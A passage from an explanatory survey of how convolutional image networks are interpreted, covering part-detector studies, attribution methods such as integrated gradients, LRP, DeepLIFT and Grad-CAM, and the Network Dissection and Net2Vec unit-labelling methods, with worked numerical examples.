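The scene network scored 6.1 points lower in layer 5 than the main network, and its score barely rose from layer to layer. The researchers concluded that a network learns parts to the degree that its task needs them, which fits with what Zhou and colleagues found for objects in scenes. However, the network in the fourth row was trained from scratch on object detection, with boxes around every object, and scored no better than the scene network. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the PASCAL collection, which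 would mean that the amount of training data matters as well as the task.

Depth alone didn't help either. With only ImageNet training, the deeper VGG-16 scored slightly lower than AlexNet in layer 5, and it scored higher only after training on object detection. The gaps between the ImageNet-trained networks are a few points at most. The table includes no untrained network, so we don't know how one would score with the same box formula and search.

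Both architectures were old by the time the study appeared in a journal in 2018. The figure of 34 of 105 applies only to one version of AlexNet. The comparison with VGG-16 suggests that the average would have been similar for a deeper network of the same general design, but the study did not test ResNet-50 or its successors. The human judgements and ablations that follow come from a single layer of the main AlexNet.

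### What people saw in the same units

The PASCAL-Part annotations are incomplete. They omit door handles, for instance, so a unit that detected door handles perfectly would count as a failure. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also asked human annotators 4,096 questions, one for each pairing of the 256 layer-5 units with the 16 object classes. For each question, an annotator looked at the ten images that activated the unit most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, and named any theme that at least seven of the images shared. Two expert annotators each took half the classes, plus one class from the other's half as a check, and they chose the same answer for 79% of the shared questions.

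For an average class, 7% of the units responded to a semantic part, 3% to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, including colours and textures, fragments of parts (the area between a dog's eyes and nose), and combinations of parts such as a bird's legs and beak. The annotators found no consistent theme for the other 78%.

These percentages are per object class, and a unit can have a different theme in each class. One unit responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. It looks polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, but the researchers suggested that it might respond to a higher-order pattern that people don't notice. All three parts touch the ground, which may be a clue, but naming the parts isn't enough to show which description is right.

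### Why the two tests disagree

Based on the annotators' judgements, 59 of the 105 parts in PASCAL-Part emerged, compared with 34 based on average precision (AP). The annotators also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't include, such as a bicycle's spokes and a car's grille.

Most of the gap arises because AP covers the whole collection, while the annotators saw only the top ten images per class. For example, a unit for cat ears might be tested on 80 photographs of cats, each with one visible ear, and have one peak in each photograph. If the eight strongest peaks fall on ears and the next two on something else, an annotator would write "ear" and the unit would pass. If only every fifth one of the remaining 70 peaks falls on an ear, the unit finds 22 of the 80 ears and its AP is 16, far below 30. Both results are correct, because most of the unit's ten strongest peaks fall on ears but most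 of its peaks overall do not.

AP also requires an accurate box. An annotator who sees a highlight on an ear will accept it even if no formula could turn the peak into a box of the right size. So some parts that failed by AP may have had units that responded to them reliably but located them only roughly.

Later work supports testing a unit on the whole dataset rather than only on its top images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six photographs, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active only for the dogs and the cat. These three are all both pets and animals, so checking only the active photographs gives the labels "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score. IoU, applied here to photographs instead of pixels, is 3/3 for "pet" but 3/6 for "animal", because three of the animals leave the unit inactive.

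Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scoring methods on units in vision and language models. In one test, they took a good label for a unit, doubled the number of inputs with that label by adding it to others at random, and checked whether the score fell, as it should when a label becomes too broad. The score based on highly activating inputs, which they call "recall" and object-detection papers would call precision, did not fall for any unit. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is essentially AP, fell for more than 99% of them. It also passed the opposite test, in which they deleted half of the correct labels. Passing both tests is a minimum requirement and doesn't justify any particular threshold, such as an AP of 30.

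However, the annotators recognised only 24 of the 34 parts that passed by AP, which points to a weakness in the AP count. Four of the other ten were animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred narrower names such as "belly" and "back". Another four were whole sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, and one was the body of a bottle. These are mostly large regions, and they include the torsos and bottle bodies for which edge units in the first layer also scored above 30. The best estimate of how many named parts this layer detected is probably the 24 that passed both tests, though combinations of units may have detected them in the AP test.

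### Which units and parts affect the score

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues called a unit discriminative for a class if zeroing it lowered the average class score by more than two standard deviations, measured over the 256 units. Each class had about 9 such units, though cars had only 7. The 16 classes had 105 discriminative units between them, so few were shared between classes.

The count of 9 depends partly on the cutoff of two standard deviations. If the 256 values were normally distributed noise around zero, about 6 would still exceed that cutoff. The discriminative units were not just noise, though, because zeroing them together did far more damage than zeroing all the others.

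About 40% of the discriminative units responded to a semantic part, compared with 7% of all units. Another 30% responded to things such as fragments or assemblies of parts, and 4% to background. Another 18% responded to nothing the annotators could name, compared with 78% of all units. Some of this last difference may be trivial, since a unit that is almost inactive for a class can neither show a clear theme nor affect the score. Still, the early pictures may have been so persuasive because the units that matter most to a class are also the most likely to look like part detectors.

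In the final experiment, the researchers left the network intact and removed parts from the photographs. They set every pixel of a part to the average colour of the training images and measured how far the class score fell. The outline of the part remained visible, so the network could still have used its shape.

The wheel was the only part that mattered much for bicycles. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows for buses, whose wheels are often hidden in the PASCAL photographs. Removing the torso had a large effect for horses and cows and a smaller one for cats and dogs. Many photographs of pets are close-ups of the head, and dogs' bodies vary more than horses'. The most discriminative units broadly agreed with the ablations. Those for cats were mostly active on the head, and those for bicycles on the wheels.

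Across all the parts, the fall in the score had a correlation of 0.65 with the AP from the detection test. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues concluded that parts which help to recognise an object emerge much more than other parts. But the fall in the score also had a correlation of 0.87 with the size of the part, which is unsurprising, because blacking out a torso removes far more of the animal than blacking out an ear. AP rises with size too. The standard formula for the correlation that remains once size is held constant gives

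(0.65 − 0.87 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.12.

This figure is rough because it was calculated from rounded correlations, but it suggests that size explains most of the relationship. The small parts that scored well are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads each had an AP of around 60, even though they take up only about a fifth of the object.

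## 2015–2017: attribution methods built on stated rules

By 2014, researchers had three rules for sending a signal back through a ReLU, but little reason to prefer one over another. Starting in 2015, several groups first stated what an attribution should do, such as account for the whole of a score, and then designed a calculation to do it.

### Saturation

The main complaint about the plain gradient was that it can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave an example with one input and one ReLU:

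f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Beyond that, the ReLU's input is negative, so its output is 0 and f stays at 1. Suppose x stands for how much of a wheel is visible, and f for the evidence that the picture shows a car. At x = 2 the evidence is 1, and all of it depends on the wheel, because f would be 0 if x were 0. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, because a slightly larger or smaller x leaves f unchanged. Researchers call this saturation.

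Covering part of the image can fail in the same way. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either input is set to 0. If a network's output depended on the two visible wheels of a car in this way, covering one wheel at a time with a grey square would not change the output, so neither wheel would appear to matter.

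They also pointed out that gradients can be discontinuous. The gradient of ReLU(x − 10) is 0 just below x = 10 and 1 just above it, so a saliency map can change abruptly when the output has hardly changed.

### Gradient times input

The simplest fix is to multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. The idea comes from linear models. If the score is S = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the inputs are 4 and 1, the products are 12 and 2, which add up to the score of 14. The gradient (3, 2) shows how sensitive the score is to each input, and the products are supposed to show how much each input contributes to it.

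Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't solve saturation, because the gradient at x = 2 is 0 and so the product is also 0. The products don't always add up to the score either. For the earlier toy network that computes x × y, the gradient at x = 2, y = 2 is (2, 2), so the products are 4 and 4. They total 8, but the score is 4.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) described two side effects of multiplying the gradient by the input. First, the product looks sharper than the gradient, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradients have none. Second, a pixel with the value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. If 0 means black, a network may correctly recognise a black ball on a white background, but the ball will never show up on the map. A black tyre would be missing for the same reason.

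Shrikumar and colleagues explain that the method implicitly compares every pixel with zero. It therefore has a baseline, usually a black image, even if the user never chose one.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) based their method on a conservation law. The method sets the output's relevance equal to its score, then passes that relevance down layer by layer, keeping the total the same, until all of it lies on the pixels. A positive value is supposed to mean evidence for the class, and a negative value evidence against it.

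Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input added to the unit's sum on the forward pass. For example, if three inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1, the sum is 6, and a relevance of 12 splits into 8, 6 and −2. The relevance of each unit in the lower layer is the total of the shares it gets from all the units above it.

The basic rule gives extreme values when the contributions nearly cancel. If they are 5 and −4.9, the sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 becomes 50 and −49. Bach and colleagues offered two remedies:

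- The ε-rule moves the sum away from zero by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.4 the shares are 10 and −9.8. They total only 0.2, so the rule loses 0.8 of the relevance.
- The αβ-rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately and gives the two groups weights that add up to 1. With weights of 2 and −1, the shares are 2 and −1, which total 1.

Users can apply different rules to different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used the ε-rule for the fully connected layer and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers. Two LRP maps of the same photograph, made from the same network, can therefore differ only because of the rules chosen.

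Shrikumar and colleagues note that LRP's basic rule, without a stabiliser, is equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor. Sundararajan and colleagues count LRP among the methods that deal with saturation, but the basic rule fails to do so in their own example. At x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0 and the constant 1 supplies the whole score, so the constant receives all the relevance and x receives none. Bach and colleagues do allow users to redistribute a constant's share to the inputs, which would change this result.

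Conservation is a weak requirement by itself. Bach and colleagues give a formula that satisfies it but always assigns every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against the prediction. Dividing the score equally among all the pixels would also satisfy conservation.

They therefore also tested their maps on handwritten digits, with pixels coded from −1 for white to 1 for black. The score for the correct digit fell quickly when they inverted the pixels with the highest relevance, and slowly when they inverted pixels with relevance near zero. Some of the most relevant pixels were blank, and inverting the most relevant blank pixels around a 3 turned it into an 8. So the maps identified pixels that the network depended on, including places where the absence of ink was evidence. Digits are an easy case, though, because inverting a pixel still gives an ordinary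 pixel value, while a photograph has no equally natural way to remove something.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) to explain why a network's output for a photograph differs from its output for a reference input, or baseline, chosen by the user. The method compares every activation on the photograph with the corresponding activation on the baseline. The contributions it assigns must add up to the difference in output.

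At each ReLU, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the gradient with the ratio of the change in the ReLU's output to the change in its input. In the saturation example, moving from x = 0 to x = 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is −1/−2 = 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula for f cancel, so the overall multiplier is also 0.5. x therefore contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in f. Like the gradient, this calculation takes one backward pass.

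The Rescale rule can mislead when the output depends on two inputs together. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the baseline is zero for both. The Rescale rule gives x₁ the whole contribution of 1 and x₂ nothing. A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input 0.5.

Shrikumar and colleagues consider the one-sided answer misleading because both inputs are relevant. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose own method also gives all the credit to x₁, say that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. The two answers fit different questions, since only x₁ currently limits the output, but the output would be 0 without x₂. If a network recognised cars by requiring both a wheel and a window, someone looking for parts would want a map showing both.

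In a test on handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues erased up to 157 of the 784 pixels to make a network mistake one digit for another. Erasing the pixels chosen by RevealCancel changed the scores more than erasing those chosen by the other methods. Integrated gradients, which also avoid saturation, did about as well as gradient times input. The researchers took this as a sign that saturation is not common on these digits, so saturation may matter little in some networks, even though it motivated much of this work.

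### Integrated gradients

The method of Sundararajan and colleagues starts at a baseline image x′, moves in a straight line to the actual image x, and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average for each pixel by the amount that the pixel changed:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2. Its average over the path is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The plain gradient is 0 because it is taken only at the end of the path, where f is flat, but integrated gradients also include the part where f rises.

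In practice, a program computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line and adds up the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the total is usually within 5% of the exact value. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the change in the score, and to use more points if they don't.

The method has helped to find a fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to an error in the network's design, which made it treat those atoms alike.

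### The axioms and the case for them

Sundararajan and colleagues chose axioms because they didn't trust the available tests. If a score falls after someone alters the pixels with high attributions, those pixels may have mattered, or the network may simply never have seen such a strange image. Comparing a map with a box around the object has a different problem, because a network may legitimately use the background. The researchers said that none of the tests they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or from unnatural test images. They proposed these requirements instead:

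| Axiom | Requirement | Case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the image and baseline differ in one input and give different outputs, that input gets a non-zero attribution | The input alone caused the change |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the output gets zero | It deserves no credit |
| Completeness | Attributions add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline | The method accounts for the whole change |
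| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | Training can reach different weights that compute the same function |
| Linearity | If a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs | The explanation should keep any additive structure |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal attributions | They play the same role |

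Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one input differs from the baseline, the whole change in the output must be attributed to it. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when people use the score's numerical value, for example to set an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top class.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" draws on earlier economics research on cost sharing to argue that only methods that add up gradients along some path from the baseline satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Among single paths, only the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, always satisfies symmetry. But the paper acknowledges that averages over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms, so the axioms don't single out integrated gradients as the only acceptable method.

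DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance. For non-negative inputs, a network that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) always gives the same output as one that computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂). But for inputs of 3 and 1 and a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Both pairs add up to the output of 1, so both satisfy completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), LRP also fails implementation invariance, while SmoothGrad and SHAP satisfy it.

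A method that satisfies implementation invariance must produce identical maps for two networks that give the same scores for every image, even if only one of them has a wheel detector. This is desirable when we want to know which inputs to credit for an output, because the internal wiring shouldn't matter for that question. But it also means the maps can't show whether a network contains a wheel detector.

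Integrated gradients can also produce identical maps for networks that compute different functions. For example, when both inputs are 2 and the baseline is zero, the method assigns 2 to each input for both of the toy networks x × y and (x² + y²)/2. Later proofs showed that methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity have more serious limits.

### Choosing the baseline

The axioms don't determine which baseline to use. In the saturation example, a baseline of 0 gives x = 2 an attribution of 1, while a baseline of 1 gives it 0, because f has the same value at 1 and at 2. Both attributions are complete and correct relative to their baselines.

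Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score isn't enough, because a very slightly altered picture of a microscope can have an elephant score of zero, and features of the microscope could then affect the attributions. For photographs they use a black image. Random noise would also qualify, but they expect black to show edges more cleanly, which is a reason based on appearance. With a black baseline, black pixels again get zero attribution, since they don't change along the path. A perfectly black tyre would therefore be invisible on the map even if the network relied on it, and a white baseline would hide a white car in the same way.

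Shrikumar and colleagues say users should choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against. Black is a natural choice for white digits on a black background, but for DNA sequences the researchers used average letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the sequence. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes two methods that average over many baselines, expected gradients and DeepSHAP, which extend integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. With these methods, the user has to choose a set of baseline images instead of a single one.

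### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to people, and showed this for one pixel along a short path of such images. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes a map, repeats this n times and averages:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image. The average is meant to show the typical sensitivity around the image instead of at one exact point. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" (2017) recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. Users can apply the same averaging to integrated gradients or guided backpropagation.

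Smilkov et al. judged SmoothGrad's maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the maps consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients. But they acknowledged that the speckles in unsmoothed maps might be accurate, because scattered pixels might really affect the network's decision. In that case, smoothing would make the map look better but represent the decision less faithfully.

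SmoothGrad doesn't solve saturation either, unless the noise moves the input into the range where the function rises. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 moves x from 2 to below 1 in only about 0.6% of copies, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

Noise can also push pixel values outside the range of real images. For a black pixel, half the noisy values are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad's maps to these impossible values.

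### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

The methods so far assign a number to each pixel. Class activation mapping (CAM) stops at the last convolutional layer and works with whole activation maps. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced the fully connected layers of several networks with a simpler ending that adds up each unit's activation map into one number and then takes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. Writing f_k(x, y) for the activation of unit k at a position and w_k for its weight for the class, the logit is

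S = Σ_k w_k Σ_(x,y) f_k(x, y) = Σ_(x,y) Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

The inner sum on the right, M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y), is the class activation map (CAM). It divides the score exactly among positions, except for a constant that the researchers left out. In the ImageNet localisation test, CAM had an error of 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for the plain gradient. Extra rules for choosing boxes reduced CAM's error to 37.1%. However, the researchers had to change and retrain the networks, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

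Grad-CAM removes the need for retraining. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the gradient of the class logit with respect to each activation map and averaged it over all positions. This average, α_k, is the weight of unit k. The map is

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

where A_k is the activation map of unit k. The ReLU keeps only positive evidence for the class. On networks with the ending that Zhou and colleagues used, the weights match theirs.

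Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1's activation map has rows (4, 0) and (2, 0), and unit 2's has rows (0, 2) and (1, 0). The gradients for unit 1 are (0.8, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2), which average 0.5. The gradients for unit 2 are (1.5, 0.5) and (1.0, 1.0), which average 1.0.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1's activation × 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2's activation × 1.0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
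| Grad-CAM map | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Three positions have the same value, but unit 1 supplies all of it at the top left, unit 2 supplies all of it at the top right, and each supplies half at the bottom left. If unit 1 responded to wheels and unit 2 to windows, the map would be equally bright in all three places, so a reader couldn't tell wheels from windows. The calculation produces a separate term for each unit, but the map shows only their sum over k.

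Units can also cancel each other. If another class had weights of 0.5 and −1, the sums would be 2, −2, 0 and 0, and the ReLU would leave only the top left bright. The bottom left would be dark even though both units are active there and have nonzero weights.

Averaging the gradients loses more information. If we multiply each activation by the gradient at its own position, the first three positions get 3.2, 1.0 and 2.2 instead of equal values. Bau points out that Grad-CAM's averaging has no simple theoretical justification and that the support for it is mainly practical.

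Part of that support comes from results on locating objects. On VGG-16, when the network could make five guesses, Grad-CAM's localisation error was 46.4%, compared with 51.5% for the gradient. CAM's error was 45.1%, but its modified network classified images less accurately. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected its units to respond to class-specific information, "say object parts", while keeping rough positions. The part counts from AlexNet support this expectation only partly, since annotators could not name a theme for most units in its last convolutional layer for a given class.

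For VGG-16, a Grad-CAM map has only 14 × 14 values and must be enlarged to cover the photograph. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. All of the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, as do the problems with that detail.

### Methods that query the network with altered images

LIME, SHAP and learned masks alter the image and measure how the score changes, as Zeiler and Fergus did with a grey square. These methods need no rule for going backwards through the network.

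LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs the network on many variations of one image and fits a simple linear model to the scores. Each variation of a photograph usually hides a different combination of patches, and the fitted weights show how much each patch mattered. These weights describe the linear model, so they explain the network only as well as the linear model approximates it on images close to the original.

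Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a payment fairly among people who worked together. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the score, and averages over every possible order. In the saturated network with two wheels, whichever wheel comes first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. Exact calculation is impractical for photographs, so software samples orders or groups pixels into patches. Sundararajan and colleagues note that even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network for an image of 100 × 100 pixels.

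Mask-learning methods search for a region whose removal or preservation has a large effect on the score. Ruth Fong and colleagues blurred the masked region instead of making it grey. The region can have any shape, but the result depends on how the method fills in the hidden area, as with the grey square. All three approaches can also produce images unlike anything in the training data.

### Which methods are still in use

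*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes CAM-type methods as widely used, and they are still usually applied to the last convolutional layer. The paper compares ten methods: Guided Grad-CAM, four newer CAM variants, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP. The older methods are therefore still standard points of comparison in 2026, though this doesn't show how often people outside research use them. In 2024, Bau thought integrated gradients was probably the most widely used gradient-based method.

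LRP and SmoothGrad were not among the ten, but *Saliency Maps* lists software that implements both. The original CAM is mostly of historical interest where Grad-CAM can replace it without retraining the network.

| Method | What it measures | Layer | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Local sensitivity multiplied by the pixel's value | Input | One value per pixel |
| LRP | Share of the score, under the chosen rules | Every layer, down to the input | One value per pixel |
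| DeepLIFT | Share of the change in score from a baseline, under the chosen rules | Every layer, down to the input | One value per pixel |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change in score along a straight path from a baseline | Input | One value per pixel |
| SmoothGrad | Average sensitivity over noisy copies of the image | Input | One value per pixel |
| CAM | Each position's share of the logit | Last convolutional layer | 13 × 13 or 14 × 14 |
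| Grad-CAM | Activations weighted by each unit's average gradient | Usually the last convolutional layer | Often 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 |
| LIME | Weight of each patch in a linear model fitted near the image | Input and output only | Usually one value per patch |
| SHAP | Average effect of adding a pixel or patch, over many orders | Input and output only | One value per pixel or patch |
| Learned masks | Region whose removal or preservation strongly affects the score | Input and output; some use gradients to find the mask | That of the mask |

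## 2017–2020: labelling units, switching them off and tracing their inputs

Counting part detectors by average precision required a separate box formula for every pair of unit and part, and it covered only parts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues at MIT (2017) developed a simpler method that could label any unit in any convolutional network with a concept from a long list. They described it in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* and applied it to dozens of networks.

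### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The method needs photographs in which every pixel has labels. The researchers merged several existing collections, including PASCAL-Part, into one called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled". It covers 1,197 concepts, including 584 objects and 234 parts, as well as scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

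Network Dissection then treats each unit as if its only job were to mark one concept:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's values exceed, counting all positions in all images. Each unit has its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
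4. For each concept, add up the pixels that the marked regions share with the concept across the whole collection, and divide by the pixels that either of them covers. This is an IoU for the collection, not for a single image.
5. Call the unit a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04, and give it the label of the highest-scoring concept. Any other concepts above the cutoff are ignored.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts among its labels, so ten dog units add only one to the total.

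### Why an IoU of 0.04 is easy to reach

Suppose the collection contains 100 heads of equal size, and a unit's marked regions cover five of them exactly and nothing else. The IoU is 5/100, or 0.05, which is enough for the unit to count as a head detector even though it misses 95 heads. Average precision (AP) drops with every missed head, so if the unit's weaker responses fall on other things, its AP is only about 5 out of 100, far below the 30 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues required.

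The marked regions don't have to be accurate either. If they cover the same total area as the concept, overlapping just under 8% of that area gives an IoU of 0.04. When each covers 0.5% of all pixels, random placement would produce an overlap of about 0.5%, so 8% is well above chance. But a label then means only that the unit responds to the concept more than chance would predict, which is much weaker than responding reliably and to little else. Each unit is also compared with a long list of concepts, so it has many opportunities to receive a label.

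A high IoU cutoff wouldn't work with this design, because a unit can mark only 0.5% of the total area. For a concept that covers 5% of the area, even a perfect unit can't score above 0.1. A unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found an aeroplane unit with an IoU of only 0.09. Using its peak activation alone, they could tell ImageNet's aeroplane photographs from its other photographs with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

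Zhou, Bau and colleagues report that the choice of cutoff affects how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the totals.

### Mostly objects, few parts

To check the labels, the researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether descriptions of AlexNet's units were valid. Other workers had written the descriptions after looking at the image patches that activated each unit most. The table counts the units whose descriptions were judged valid.

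| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Materials | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scenes | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

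Of the 194 interpretable units in layer 5, 114 were object units and only 16 (8%) were part units. Workers accepted the automatic label for the 194 units 71% of the time and the human description 91% of the time. For the part units alone, the rates were 75% and 88%.

Broden's vocabulary probably makes narrow part detectors harder to find. It has a single label for "leg", so a unit that responds only to cats' legs misses most of the pixels with that label and may fail the cutoff.

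Bau and colleagues found more parts in a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 different objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts peaked two layers earlier, at 25, where units matched only 28 objects. This order fits a network that builds objects out of parts, though a difference of three parts is small. Parts are also a looser category here, because they include the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects. The researchers used a segmentation program instead of human outlines, and let each unit mark the top 1% of its values instead of 0.5%.

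Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five network designs. ResNet had the largest number of distinct detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but VGG had the most as a share of the units in the layer. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet's objects. Twelve networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

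The labels could also change with the task. After the researchers retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of its 256 last-layer units kept the same label. One of the others had responded to white dogs and now responded to waterfalls.

### The rotation test

Szegedy and colleagues had argued in 2013 that single units are no more meaningful than random weighted sums of units. Network Dissection let researchers test this claim with a score instead of by eye.

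The researchers took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and used a rotation to replace them with 256 random combinations of those units. In a layer with two units, a and b, a rotation might replace them with 0.6a + 0.8b and −0.8a + 0.6b. An image that produced the activations (5, 1) would then produce (3.8, −3.4). The reverse rotation recovers (5, 1) exactly, so the new values contain the same information as the old ones.

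The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original, whereas it should have matched about as many if meaning lay only in the space as a whole. Partial rotations reduced the number gradually, and the drop recurred in ten repetitions on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet.

Some combinations in the rotated layer did look convincing. The top image patches for one consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than the best single unit's. So Szegedy and colleagues were right that a random direction can have coherent top images, but wrong to conclude that units are no different from random directions. The test compares units only with random directions, and a carefully chosen direction might still do better than any unit.

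The network does not need the alignment to classify well. When the researchers retrained the later layers, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original units and reached 51.7% with the rotated values.

If the next layer reverses the rotation, the rotated network gives every image the same scores as the original. Integrated gradients therefore produces the same attributions for both networks, although the rotated one has 80% fewer concept detectors.

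### Net2Vec: one unit against a learned combination

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single units with combinations of units, which the rotation test had not done. They used the more than 60,000 photographs in Broden and the 682 concepts that have outlines. For each concept, they picked the best single unit in a layer, then trained a weighted combination of all the layer's units to mark the same concept.

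The combination starts from the regions that the individual units mark. At each position it adds up the weights of the units that are above their thresholds, and it marks the position if the total is positive:

mark the position if Σ_k w_k × [unit k is above its threshold] > 0

Suppose three units have the weights 1.5, 1 and −2 for "wheel". A position where the first two are active totals 2.5, so it counts as wheel. A position where the first and third are active totals −0.5, so it does not. Here the third unit cancels the first unit's false alarm, which would be impossible with a single unit.

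On photographs held back from training, the combination of units in AlexNet's first layer did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts. The figure fell to 75.7% in the fifth layer. In a second task, which was only to detect whether the concept was somewhere in the image, the fifth-layer figure was 88.1%.

A combination can always copy the best unit by giving every other unit a weight of zero, so it should do worse than that unit only when training goes wrong. Fong and Vedaldi found that training was usually the problem, since most of the concepts for which the best unit did better had very few training examples or covered less than 1% of the image on average. This particularly affects parts, many of which are tiny.

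The combinations didn't need many units. Performance at marking regions peaked with 8 fifth-layer units for parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Performance on parts and materials then fell as more units were added, probably because training became less stable. Combinations for different concepts also shared units. For example, one fifth-layer unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

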